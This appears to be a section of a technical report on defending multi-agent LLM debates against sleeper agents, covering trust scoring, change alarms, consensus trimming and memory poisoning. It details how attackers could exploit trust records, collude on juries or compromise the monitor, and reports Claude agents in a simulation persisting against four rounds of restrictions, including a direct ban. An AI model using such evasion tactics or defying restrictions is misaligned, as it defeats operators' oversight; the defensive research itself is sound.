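The system selects jurors whose roles fit the task and whose trust is high enough. Each juror estimates the instruction's risk from 0 to 1 and states its confidence. An estimate above 0.85 counts as a vote that the instruction is harmful. The weight of each vote is the juror's trust multiplied by its confidence, and the final risk is the harmful votes' share of the total weight.

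Suppose one juror has a trust of 0.9 and votes with 90 percent confidence that an instruction is harmful. Two others vote that it is safe, one with a trust of 0.8 and 50 percent confidence, the other with a trust of 0.5 and 80 percent confidence. Multiplying trust by confidence gives weights of 0.81, 0.40 and 0.40, so the final risk is 0.81 / 1.61, or about 0.50, even though only one of the three jurors voted that the instruction was harmful.

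The verdict changes the sender's trust. If trust falls below 0.3, DynaTrust cuts all the sender's links and starts a replacement agent with the same role and neighbours but a clean memory.

Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on programming tasks in four multi-agent frameworks, each with five LLMs. Some of the coding agents were sleepers that sent harmful instructions or code once triggered. Ordinary tasks outnumbered attacks five to one. The researchers compared DynaTrust with a system that isolates an agent after one failed check.

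| Defence | Defence success | Benign tasks completed | Benign tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Immediate isolation | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

The defence success rate excludes attacks that the underlying model refused on its own. By this measure, immediate isolation was only 2.4 percentage points better than DynaTrust, but its task completion rate was 18.4 points lower. This is strong evidence for a gradual response when the audit sometimes makes mistakes. AgentShield, an existing defence that audits interactions without keeping a history, had a defence success rate of 48.7 percent.

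Much of DynaTrust's protection comes from parts other than its updates to trust over time. When the researchers switched off only these updates, the system still blocked about 80 percent of attacks on average, with a false positive rate of about 6.6 percent. The updates raised the share of attacks blocked by about 12 percentage points and cut false positives by roughly two thirds.

The jury is vulnerable to collusion because DynaTrust assumes that most selected jurors are honest. If the two jurors who voted "safe" in the example were colluding with the sender and each claimed full confidence, the risk would fall to 0.81 / 2.11, or 0.38. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a coordinated group could dominate the experts in one field and vouch for each other. The danger is greatest in small networks, where only two or three agents may have the right expertise. The jury also adds delay and cost.

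The results are also hard to apply to a debate. The attacks came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and an auditor can often recognise such a request from its text. A debate message such as "The answer is D, because..." looks harmless. To judge it, the jurors would have to decide whether D is correct, which is the question they are debating. Agent 6 may already have persuaded some of them.

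### The Beta trust rule

DynaTrust keeps two totals for each agent, good evidence a and bad evidence b. Trust is the good share:

T = a / (a + b)

This is the mean of a Beta distribution, which here describes uncertainty about the probability that the agent's next action will be safe. A safe verdict adds 1 to a, and an unsafe verdict adds a penalty Ψ to b. Li and colleagues set Ψ well above 1 so that trust falls faster than it rises. For critical tasks, such as writing code, the system can multiply both amounts so that new evidence counts more relative to the agent's past record.

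Even with a heavy penalty, a good record can protect an attacker for a long time. Suppose an agent has 20 units of good evidence and 1 of bad, and each harmful act adds 5 units of bad evidence. Its trust starts at 20/21, or 0.95. One harmful act reduces it to 20/26, or 0.77, and five reduce it to 0.43. After nine, it is 20/66, still just above DynaTrust's isolation threshold of 0.3. DynaTrust would isolate the agent only after the tenth, when its trust falls to 0.28.

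Agent 6 argues for D seven times, in rounds 4 to 10. If it began with this record and the jury condemned all seven messages, it would still finish the debate with a trust of 0.36. A larger record of good evidence would protect it for longer, so isolating it would take 19 harmful acts with 40 units of good evidence and 94 with 200.

DynaTrust's case study shows a similar delay. The 100-turn run mixed 20 attacks with normal work. The sleeper had attacked by turn 7 and attacked again at turn 34. Its trust dropped each time but partly recovered in between. DynaTrust isolated it at turn 69, when its trust reached 0.226. The replacement agent quickly reached a trust of about 0.95 and blocked another attack at turn 89.

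Li and colleagues present the long delay as useful tolerance of occasional errors. This is reasonable as long as the audit blocks each harmful instruction, because low trust is then a second line of defence. A delay of 62 turns would make the trust weight useless in a ten-round debate where listeners read every message and have no other protection.

Raising the penalty shortens the delay. With 20 units of good evidence and a penalty of 20, three harmful acts would be enough. But each mistake by the auditor then does more damage. Trust in an honest agent with the same record would fall from 0.95 to 0.49 after one wrong verdict, compared with 0.77 when the penalty is 5.

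### Forgetting old evidence

A forgetting factor prevents an agent from building up unlimited credit. Before each update, the system multiplies both totals by a number γ between 0 and 1, so older evidence gradually loses weight. The original Beta reputation system also discounted older feedback this way, as Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) note in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*.

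With γ = 0.9, an agent's good evidence cannot exceed 10 units, however long it behaves well. If the penalty is 5 and the agent starts with the full 10 units and no bad evidence, one harmful act reduces its trust to 0.64, two to 0.46, three to 0.35 and four to 0.28. The fourth act therefore leads to isolation, whether the agent had behaved well for 50 actions or 5,000. Without forgetting, an agent with 200 units of good evidence could commit 93 harmful acts without being isolated.

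| Forgetting factor | Most good evidence an agent can hold | Harmful acts before isolation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 units | 4 |
| 0.95 | 20 units | 8 |
| None | Unlimited | 10 with a record of 20 units, 94 with 200 |

Four acts is still slow for a debate. If agent 6 had this record and turned hostile in round 4, it would cross the threshold in round 7, after the others had read at least three of its arguments for D. But a system that uses trust as a continuous weight would start reducing agent 6's influence after the first bad verdict.

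The drawback is that the system forgets bad behaviour too. After the four harmful acts, seven good ones would bring the agent's trust back above 0.5. With no forgetting and the earlier record of 20 good units, an agent that had just crossed the threshold would need more than 30 good acts. A patient attacker could therefore alternate between attacks and good behaviour.

Forgetting doesn't change where trust settles in the long run. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, show that if an agent behaves well in a share ρ of its actions, its trust approaches

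T* = ρ / (ρ + Ψ(1 − ρ))

The forgetting factor affects only how quickly trust settles. With a penalty of 3, an agent that behaves well 90 percent of the time settles at 0.75. With a penalty of 5, an agent that does harm in one action out of five settles at 0.44, so its trust may never fall below a threshold of 0.3 if it spreads its attacks evenly. It would have to do harm in almost a third of its actions for its long-run trust to fall that low.

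A penalty of 20 reduces that tolerated share to about a tenth. But the rule uses only the auditor's verdicts, so an honest agent would also end up near the threshold if the auditor wrongly condemned a tenth of its actions. The operator should therefore measure how often the auditor condemns honest agents' actions before choosing the penalty.

### What happens while an agent is silent

Forgetting old evidence can also change an agent's trust score while the agent is inactive. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that several agents maintain, avoids this by shrinking the totals of positive and negative evidence by the same proportion. The inactive agent's score stays the same, but it rests on less evidence, so the agent's next few actions will change it more.

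Chard and colleagues' Cairn is a service through which agents rate tools, data sources and each other. Old evidence decays with a half-life of three days, so the score of an agent that nobody has rated recently drifts towards the neutral starting point of 0.5, whether its reputation was good or bad. This prevents agents from relying on an old reputation, but it also raises the scores of agents that have behaved badly.

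In simulations where some agents answered correctly at first and then always wrongly, Cairn detected 95 percent of these agents before the simulation ended. Once Cairn had flagged an agent, the others rarely used it, so the evidence against it faded. They then tried it again, and Cairn flagged it again. Each cycle gives the attacker another chance to do harm.

Blocking distrusted agents completely made the detection of liars much less accurate. Chard and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which agents to ask, using the F1 score, which combines the share of liars caught with the share of accusations that were correct. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose peers at random and 0.94 when they favoured peers with better scores. It fell to 0.07 when they refused to use any peer that scored below a fixed threshold or had too little evidence, because low-rated agents got no work and so produced no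 new evidence.

The same thing could happen in a debate if the operator stops scoring an agent after isolating it. An honest agent that the monitor had wrongly flagged could then never regain trust. The operator can avoid this by continuing to collect and score the isolated agent's answers while hiding them and its arguments from the other agents. This requires some extra model calls.

The half-life also has to suit the task. Three days makes sense for a public service whose quality changes slowly, but in a ten-minute debate, evidence would lose less than 1 percent of its weight. For debates, it's better to discount evidence per round or per question.

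### Newer trust schemes

Nipu and colleagues argue that a single trust score can hide a serious problem, because an agent may remain cooperative while its answers become unreliable. They keep five Beta scores for each agent, covering its behaviour, adherence to its role, social accountability, compliance with institutional rules and the reliability of its claims. A low reliability score pulls down the other four. The system then combines the scores, giving the most weight to the lowest, and lets an agent use a risky tool only while the combined score stays above a threshold.

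In a simulation, a sleeper agent's share of reliable claims dropped from about 90 to 30 percent at step 80, while its behaviour remained cooperative. The system withdrew the agent's access an average of 3.1 steps later, which a score based on behaviour alone would never have triggered.

This looks much faster than DynaTrust, but the combined score was probably already close to the threshold before the attack. With the simulation's forgetting factor of 0.985 and penalty of 3, the reliability score would take about ten steps to fall from its normal 0.75 to the threshold of 0.55, yet the combined score crossed it in about three. Honest agents might therefore lose access by chance, and the results include no false positive rate. The simulation also contained no LLMs, and it assumed that the system could check each kind of trust at every step.

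*SGTO-MAS* (2026) calculates an agent's trust score as a running average of its recent compliance minus a penalty for risk. It corrects the score for agents with little history, so that a newcomer does not receive high trust after a few good actions. DynaTrust, by contrast, starts every agent at full trust. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) discards old evidence when a provider changes the model behind an agent, because one model's record is weak evidence of how its replacement will behave.

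Agents can also track trust without a central owner. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026), each agent keeps its own record of its peers and adds reports from selected witnesses, giving those reports less weight than its own experience. This limits the damage from a few false reports. Cairn pools ratings from many agents, so no single rating can move a score far.

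Peer ratings still depend on honest raters. In Cairn's simulations, agents that gave everyone else the lowest rating did little damage while they were a minority, but as they approached half the group, the system began to flag almost all the honest agents. In a six-agent debate, an attacker could reach that point by persuading two other agents, without compromising them. Once persuaded, agents 2 and 4 would sincerely rate the defenders of C as wrong.

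## Joining the alarm to the trust update

An alarm protects the group only if something acts on it. When cheating spread among the 100 agents in the Google DeepMind study, some of the others tried to stop it but, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026), lacked the tools. Trust schemes can reduce an agent's influence, but a long record of good behaviour may protect the agent for many rounds after it turns hostile. An alarm that also lowers the flagged agent's trust weight could address both problems.

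Each of the closest tested systems lacks either the alarm or the trust update. Li and colleagues adjust trust without testing for a change. Dubey's *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* follows detection with a repair, but its agents work alone, so there are no trust weights to adjust. The procedure below combines the two parts and has no measured detection rate or attack success rate.

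### The procedure, round by round

Before the debate, the operator fits the baseline to honest debates, sets one alarm threshold for the whole run, and gives every agent equal trust.

1. In round 0, every agent answers alone, and the system stores the answers.
2. In each later round, the agents write their replies, and the system holds the messages back until the monitor has examined them.
3. The monitor calculates each agent's opinion residual, using the trust weights currently in force, and adds the standardised score to that agent's CUSUM.
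4. If an agent's total passes the threshold, the system cuts its trust weight, say from 0.2 to 0.02, and divides the difference among the other speakers. It then delivers the messages.
5. The system shrinks the suspect's earlier record.
6. The operator checks the suspect's reason for changing and gives it questions with known answers.
7. Depending on the results, the operator restores the suspect's weight, isolates it or replaces it. The debate then continues from step 2.

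In the running example, with agents based on Ministral-3-14B, agent 6's switch in round 4 scores about 5.7 and triggers the alarm immediately. The other agents have not yet read agent 6's argument for D, so none of them receives it at full weight. With the coefficients used earlier, the opinion model predicts that agent 2 will give D a probability of about 0.056 in round 5, instead of 0.11. If the alarm came only in round 6, two of agent 6's messages would already have arrived at full weight.

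Holding the messages back need not slow the debate much if the monitor is as lightweight as Dubey's, but having an LLM judge every message would take far longer.

Shrinking the record stops a suspect's old good behaviour from outweighing new bad behaviour. Suppose agent 6 has 20 units of good evidence and 1 of bad, and the system multiplies both by 0.1 after the alarm. Its trust score stays at 0.95 because the ratio of good to bad evidence hasn't changed. But if it fails one check with a penalty of 5, its score falls to 2/7.1, or 0.28, which is below DynaTrust's isolation threshold. With the full record, the score would have fallen only to 0.77. An honest agent that passes the check loses almost nothing. Because the score doesn't fall until a check fails, the system has to cut the trust weight separately.

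Known-answer questions are better at confirming a suspicion than at clearing an agent. An honest agent that normally gets 80 percent right would miss three in a row less than 1 percent of the time, but an attacker that targets only the question under debate can answer all three correctly.

The operator could ask an LLM judge for a second opinion, but shouldn't let it overrule the monitor. On one of Dubey's collections of runs, a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge caught 55 percent of failures and wrongly flagged 5 percent of healthy runs. It caught every case in which the agent's goal had changed, but only 18 percent of those with corrupted context. The monitor caught all of the corrupted-context cases. A safer rule would let either one keep a suspect at low weight, and isolate the suspect only if both flag it or a direct check fails.

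### Restoring, isolating or replacing the suspect

| Result of the checks | Response |
|---|---|
| The suspect's reason is sound | Restore its weight and pass the correction on |
| Its reason is hard to check, but its known answers are right | Keep the weight low and raise it in steps |
| Its reason is false, or it misses several known answers | Isolate it, but keep scoring its answers |
| Its memory or instructions are corrupt | Replace it with a clean copy |
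| A model or tool update changed all the agents | Restore every weight and rebuild the baseline |

When the operator clears a suspect, the monitor has to treat the new position as normal. Otherwise, an agent that keeps defending D among five supporters of C will continue to produce a residual of about 0.40 per round. With Ministral's typical error, this residual would trigger another alarm within two rounds, even if CUSUM restarted from zero.

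Restoring trust too fast helps an attacker that can behave well for a while. Under the sparse scheme of Abedini and colleagues, four correct answers to scored questions would raise an agent's trust from zero to about 0.58, which is higher than the 0.5 a newcomer receives. The operator could instead raise the weight in steps, from 0.02 to 0.05, 0.1 and then 0.2, and run a new check before each increase.

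DynaTrust, by Li and colleagues, replaces an agent by starting a clean copy before cutting the suspect's links, which keeps a programming team running without a gap. A debate can do without one agent for a round, so cutting the links first makes more sense here. The clean copy should also start with moderate rather than full trust, in case the problem is in the model.

### What a delay costs

In the earlier takeover example, the wholly agreeable agents keep half of their current belief in each round and give the attacker a weight of 0.2. If they all start with the same opinion in a fully connected network, the gap between them and the attacker shrinks by 10 percent per round. If the system cuts the weight to 0.02, the gap shrinks by 1 percent per round. The table follows from the update equation of Abedini and colleagues.

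| When the system cuts the weight | How far the honest agents have moved towards the attacker after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Never | 65% |
| After five rounds | 44% |
| After two rounds | 25% |
| Before they read the first message | 10% |

Most of the damage happens before the system cuts the trust weight. With a delay of five rounds, the honest agents have already moved 41 percent of the way when the system reacts, and even a weight of zero would not move them back. Detecting the attack one round earlier is therefore more useful than cutting the weight further.

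The delay matters much more if the attacker is the hub of a star. Each leaf has only one neighbour, whose weight must be 1, so the gap between the leaf's opinion and the attacker's halves every round. After two rounds, the leaves have moved 75 percent of the way. The only good defence is to examine the hub's message before the leaves read it.

A fixed positive weight only delays the takeover of agents like these, because the gap shrinks by the same fraction every round and nothing draws the agents back to their first answers. With a weight of 0.02, they take about 105 rounds to move as far as they did in ten rounds with a weight of 0.2. The takeover fails only if the weight reaches zero or shrinks fast enough. If it started at 0.2 and halved every round, the honest agents would never move more than about 19 percent of the way.

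Cutting the weight does not undo earlier persuasion either. Fully agreeable agents keep their shifted positions after the attacker is gone, because they now agree with each other. Agents that put a weight of 0.1 on their prior would recover only 10 percent of the remaining shift per round. The operator can instead restore the listeners from copies saved before the change and rerun the rounds since then. Dubey's similar repair of single agents raised overall task success from 52 to 73 percent, with about one extra model call per run. Rerunning two rounds with five listeners would take ten calls, plus any needed to check the suspect.

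If the monitor detects a shift in the group but cannot identify which agent caused it, it can make every agent more cautious. Abedini and colleagues suggest telling agents to think critically before they accept a peer's claim. In the example, if the honest agents kept 80 percent of their current belief from the third round on, they would end up 42 percent of the way to the attacker's belief, compared with 25 percent if the system cut the attacker's weight. Making every agent more cautious avoids blaming any particular one, but it also slows agreement among honest agents.

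### Discarding extreme values

Control theorists have studied how machines can agree on a number when some of them send false values. In *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (2013), Heath LeBlanc and colleagues analyse a rule that needs no alarm. Each honest agent discards the F highest of its neighbours' values that are above its own, and the F lowest of those below it. If there are F or fewer values on either side, it discards all of them on that side. It then takes a weighted average of its own value and the values that remain.

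F is the largest number of attackers the rule is meant to withstand. The guarantee assumes that each attacker sends the same value to all its neighbours, and that the weights on the values an agent keeps stay above some positive minimum. Under these assumptions, the honest agents in a fixed network are guaranteed to converge on a common value within the range of their own starting values, whatever values the attackers send, if and only if the network is (F+1, F+1)-robust.

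For one attacker, the network must be (2, 2)-robust. This means that for any two separate, non-empty groups of agents, at least one of these conditions holds:

- Every agent in one of the groups has at least two neighbours outside that group.
- At least two agents, counted across both groups, have at least two neighbours outside their own group.

A complete network of six agents meets this condition for up to two attackers. The smaller of any two separate groups has at most three members, so each member has at least three neighbours outside the group, the number needed to tolerate two attackers. The limit falls to one attacker if attackers can send different values to different neighbours.

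In the running example, with F = 1, agent 2 has a probability of 0.05 for D and receives four values of 0.05 and one of 0.85. It discards the 0.85 and stays at 0.05. The other honest agents do the same, so agent 6 has no influence from the moment it switches.

A star fails the test because two leaves, each taken as a group of one, have only the hub as a neighbour. With F = 1, a leaf discards the hub's value whenever it differs from its own, so the leaf never changes its value. This protects the leaves from a hostile hub but also stops them learning from an honest one. The hub still receives values from five leaves and can safely discard one extreme value at each end, but the group cannot reach agreement unless its members already agree.

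The theorem does not carry over well to agents that exchange text. Discarding an agent's number leaves its argument in the listener's prompt, so the system would have to withhold the whole message. Agent 6 could also report 0.05 for D while its message argues for D, and the rule would keep that report. The proof assumes that honest agents average beliefs, but Pokharel and Dantu found that honest LLM agents sometimes move outside the range of everyone's starting beliefs. A smaller problem is that trimming each option in a belief vector separately can leave probabilities that don't add up to 1.

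The rule also treats corrections the same way as attacks. If agent 6 is right about D, the others will ignore it until a second agent finds the same mistake. Staying within the honest agents' range helps only if that range includes the right answer, and agents that share a model may all start out wrong.

### Accumulating noisy trust observations

Michal Yemini and colleagues take a different approach in *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems* (2022). They assume that agents have some evidence about each other besides the values they exchange. In every round, agent i receives a noisy trust observation oᵢⱼ between 0 and 1 about neighbour j, and it keeps a running total:

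Bᵢⱼ(t) = Σ (oᵢⱼ(k) − ½)

Agent i includes j in its average only while the total is at least zero. The observations must average above ½ for honest neighbours and below ½ for attackers. They must also be independent, and those about a given neighbour must have the same distribution in every round. The attackers' values must be bounded, and the honest agents must still form a connected network if the attackers are removed.

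Under these conditions, every honest agent eventually classifies all its neighbours correctly, with probability one, and the honest agents converge on a common value. This holds even if attackers outnumber honest agents, a condition under which the trimming rule would fail. The attackers can still distort the final value before the honest agents identify them. Honest agents can reduce this distortion by collecting observations for longer before they start averaging.

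In a complete network of six agents, the honest agents are always connected to each other. In a star, they stay connected if the attacker is a leaf but not if it is the hub, in which case the guarantee no longer applies.

The guarantee also applies only in the long run, and debates are short. Suppose each observation is a verdict of "honest" or "hostile" that is right 70 percent of the time. After ten independent verdicts, a listener would still have a 15 percent chance of trusting an attacker and a 5 percent chance of distrusting an honest agent.

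An agent that switches midway breaks the assumption of a constant distribution. Agent 6 would gain about 0.2 per round in its four honest rounds and lose 0.2 per round afterwards. On average, its total would return to zero in round 7 and become negative only in round 8. CUSUM avoids this delay because it doesn't let an agent build up gains that offset later losses.

The independence assumption also looks unrealistic for text. Yemini and colleagues consider robots, which can get evidence from the physical properties of a radio signal. For LLM agents, the evidence usually comes from an auditor that reads the messages, and the attacker can write them to satisfy the auditor. If the auditor accepts agent 6's argument once, it will probably accept the same argument again, so ten verdicts may contain little more information than one.

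Both results can still guide design. Trimming could limit the damage in the rounds before an alarm, especially in a well-connected group. The work on trust observations shows the value of evidence from outside the debate, such as execution logs, known-answer questions and isolated copies.

### False accusations

When attacks are rare, most alarms are false, as the calculation for MAStitch showed. A mild response does little harm if the suspect agrees with everyone else, but the monitor tends to flag agents that disagree. If agent 6 has found a real mistake and keeps its full weight, the opinion model predicts that the others will eventually give D a probability of 0.41. If its weight is cut to 0.02, the predicted probability is only 0.11. In the model, the cut would reduce the influence of a lie by the same amount, so the group's accuracy depends on how soon the operator checks the reason.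 A low weight should therefore expire after a round or two unless a check confirms the suspicion.

An attacker could also use false self-reports to get an honest follower accused in its place. Before acting on an alarm, the system should therefore look at the messages the suspect has read and test their senders too.

### How the response changes the data

After the system cuts agent 6's weight, the other agents should follow it less. If the monitor still uses the old weight of 0.2, it will predict 0.11 for agent 2 in round 5, but the actual value will be only 0.056. The gap is about 1.3 standard deviations for Gemini 3 Flash, whose typical error is 0.045. If this small error recurred every round, a CUSUM that counts deviations in either direction, with k = 0.5 and h = 4, would flag all five honest agents in round 10 only because they had correctly started following agent 6 less.

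Using the new weight in the prediction fixes this in the opinion model, but a real LLM may not respond to a label of 0.02 as the equation assumes. The operator can measure the response in honest debates by cutting a randomly chosen agent's weight and recording how the other agents' opinions change. The baseline should also include these debates, so that the monitor has data from groups in which the defence is active.

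Acting on an alarm can also produce what looks like further evidence for it. If agent 6 is right, the others would normally start to move towards D, and the distance between them would shrink. With its influence cut, they stay at C, and agent 6 still looks isolated. If the monitor counts this distance as new evidence, it will rate agent 6 as more suspect because of its own earlier action. The decision to isolate agent 6 should therefore rely on evidence that the cut cannot affect, such as a calculation, a source document or an answer from an isolated copy.

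Stronger restrictions can disrupt a group's behaviour in ways that no simple model would predict. The startup Emergence AI ran a virtual town of ten Claude agents, which decided to contact people outside the simulation. According to Inc. Russia, the agents kept pursuing this goal through four rounds of restrictions, including a direct ban in the system prompt. When the researchers closed the channel, the agents agreed on a "vow of silence" and sent each other about 81 percent fewer messages, although their instructions were to keep working. A monitor that relied on normal message traffic would have needed a new baseline immediately.

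### A compromised monitor

The loop lets one component, the monitor, set every agent's influence. Suppose an attacker takes over the monitor in the fully connected network and makes the honest agents give agent 6 a weight of 1. The formula of Abedini and colleagues then gives agent 6 a share of 0.83 in the final opinion, the same as an attacker at the hub of a star network. The attacker could also silence honest agents one at a time, raising an alarm about each to justify it.

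A monitor that includes an LLM is easier to attack because it reads text written by the agents it monitors. A statistical test that receives only numbers can't follow malicious instructions, though false self-reports can still mislead it. The system that applies the weights should enforce its own limits, such as capping any agent's weight at 0.3, allowing only one cut per round, and requiring a second, separate check before isolating an agent. These limits would slow the response to a coordinated attack, but they would also limit the damage a compromised monitor could do.

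The operator should store the alarms and weight changes where neither the agents nor the monitor can edit them. The operator can then replay a debate with a clean monitor and look for weight cuts that the evidence does not support.

### Harm that appears late

The Claude town was one of eight in Emergence AI's experiment. As Inc. Russia describes it, seven towns each used a single model, and the eighth mixed several. Between the fourth and seventh days, the researchers attacked in three waves. They sent a malicious link from an unknown sender, then a similar message that seemed to come from another resident, and finally a message with the malicious instructions in its text.

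In all seven towns that lasted long enough to face this attack, agents recognised the threat and warned the others. Some still interacted with the malicious content, and a few saved it in long-term memory as useful technical information. The 46-hour delay mentioned earlier comes from this experiment, in which one agent tried to open the link again long after the attack had ended. Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway* points out that the problem could have seemed to be over if someone had checked right after the attack.

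Warnings had limited success against false information too. On the tenth day, every agent received a forged memo about a law that would shut their world down. Several DeepSeek agents checked the claim and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version continued to circulate. In the Claude town, the public correction took two days.

Emergence AI designed its platform to study this kind of delayed effect. Its earlier paper, *Emergence World* (2026), argues that researchers should measure whether a compromise spreads and how the population recovers, as well as whether one agent resists an attack. But each of the eight towns ran only once, so the results show that a delayed revisit can happen but not how often. The press accounts also differ on the number of worlds. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, describes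 seven rather than eight in what appears to be the same study, under the name Emergence World 2.

More systematic tests suggest that stored attacks are a common weakness. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) used 16 scenarios in which an email or calendar invitation carried a malicious instruction. On average, agents without an active defence stored the instruction in 98 percent of cases, and the activation rate after a later, harmless request was 60 percent. Agents using a memory system called ExpeL were less likely to act on the instruction, because ExpeL treats memories as past examples rather than established facts. According to *MemHarmBench* (2026), an agent may save an outside instruction as a rule or preference.

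In the running example, isolating agent 6 would not remove a note favouring D that agent 2 had already saved. In a later debate on the same question, agent 2 might therefore answer D in round 0. The monitor would detect no change during that debate, and a trust scheme that scored the answer would lower trust in agent 2, although agent 6 was the source.

The operator therefore needs to record which messages led to which memories. After confirming an attack, it can search the memories of every agent that read the suspect's messages and delete or quarantine the affected entries. It should do the same with shared files, and check that any saved copies it uses for a restart were made before the attack. For agents that keep their memories, the operator should repeat the original question days later, with the suspect absent, and compare the answers with those of clean copies.
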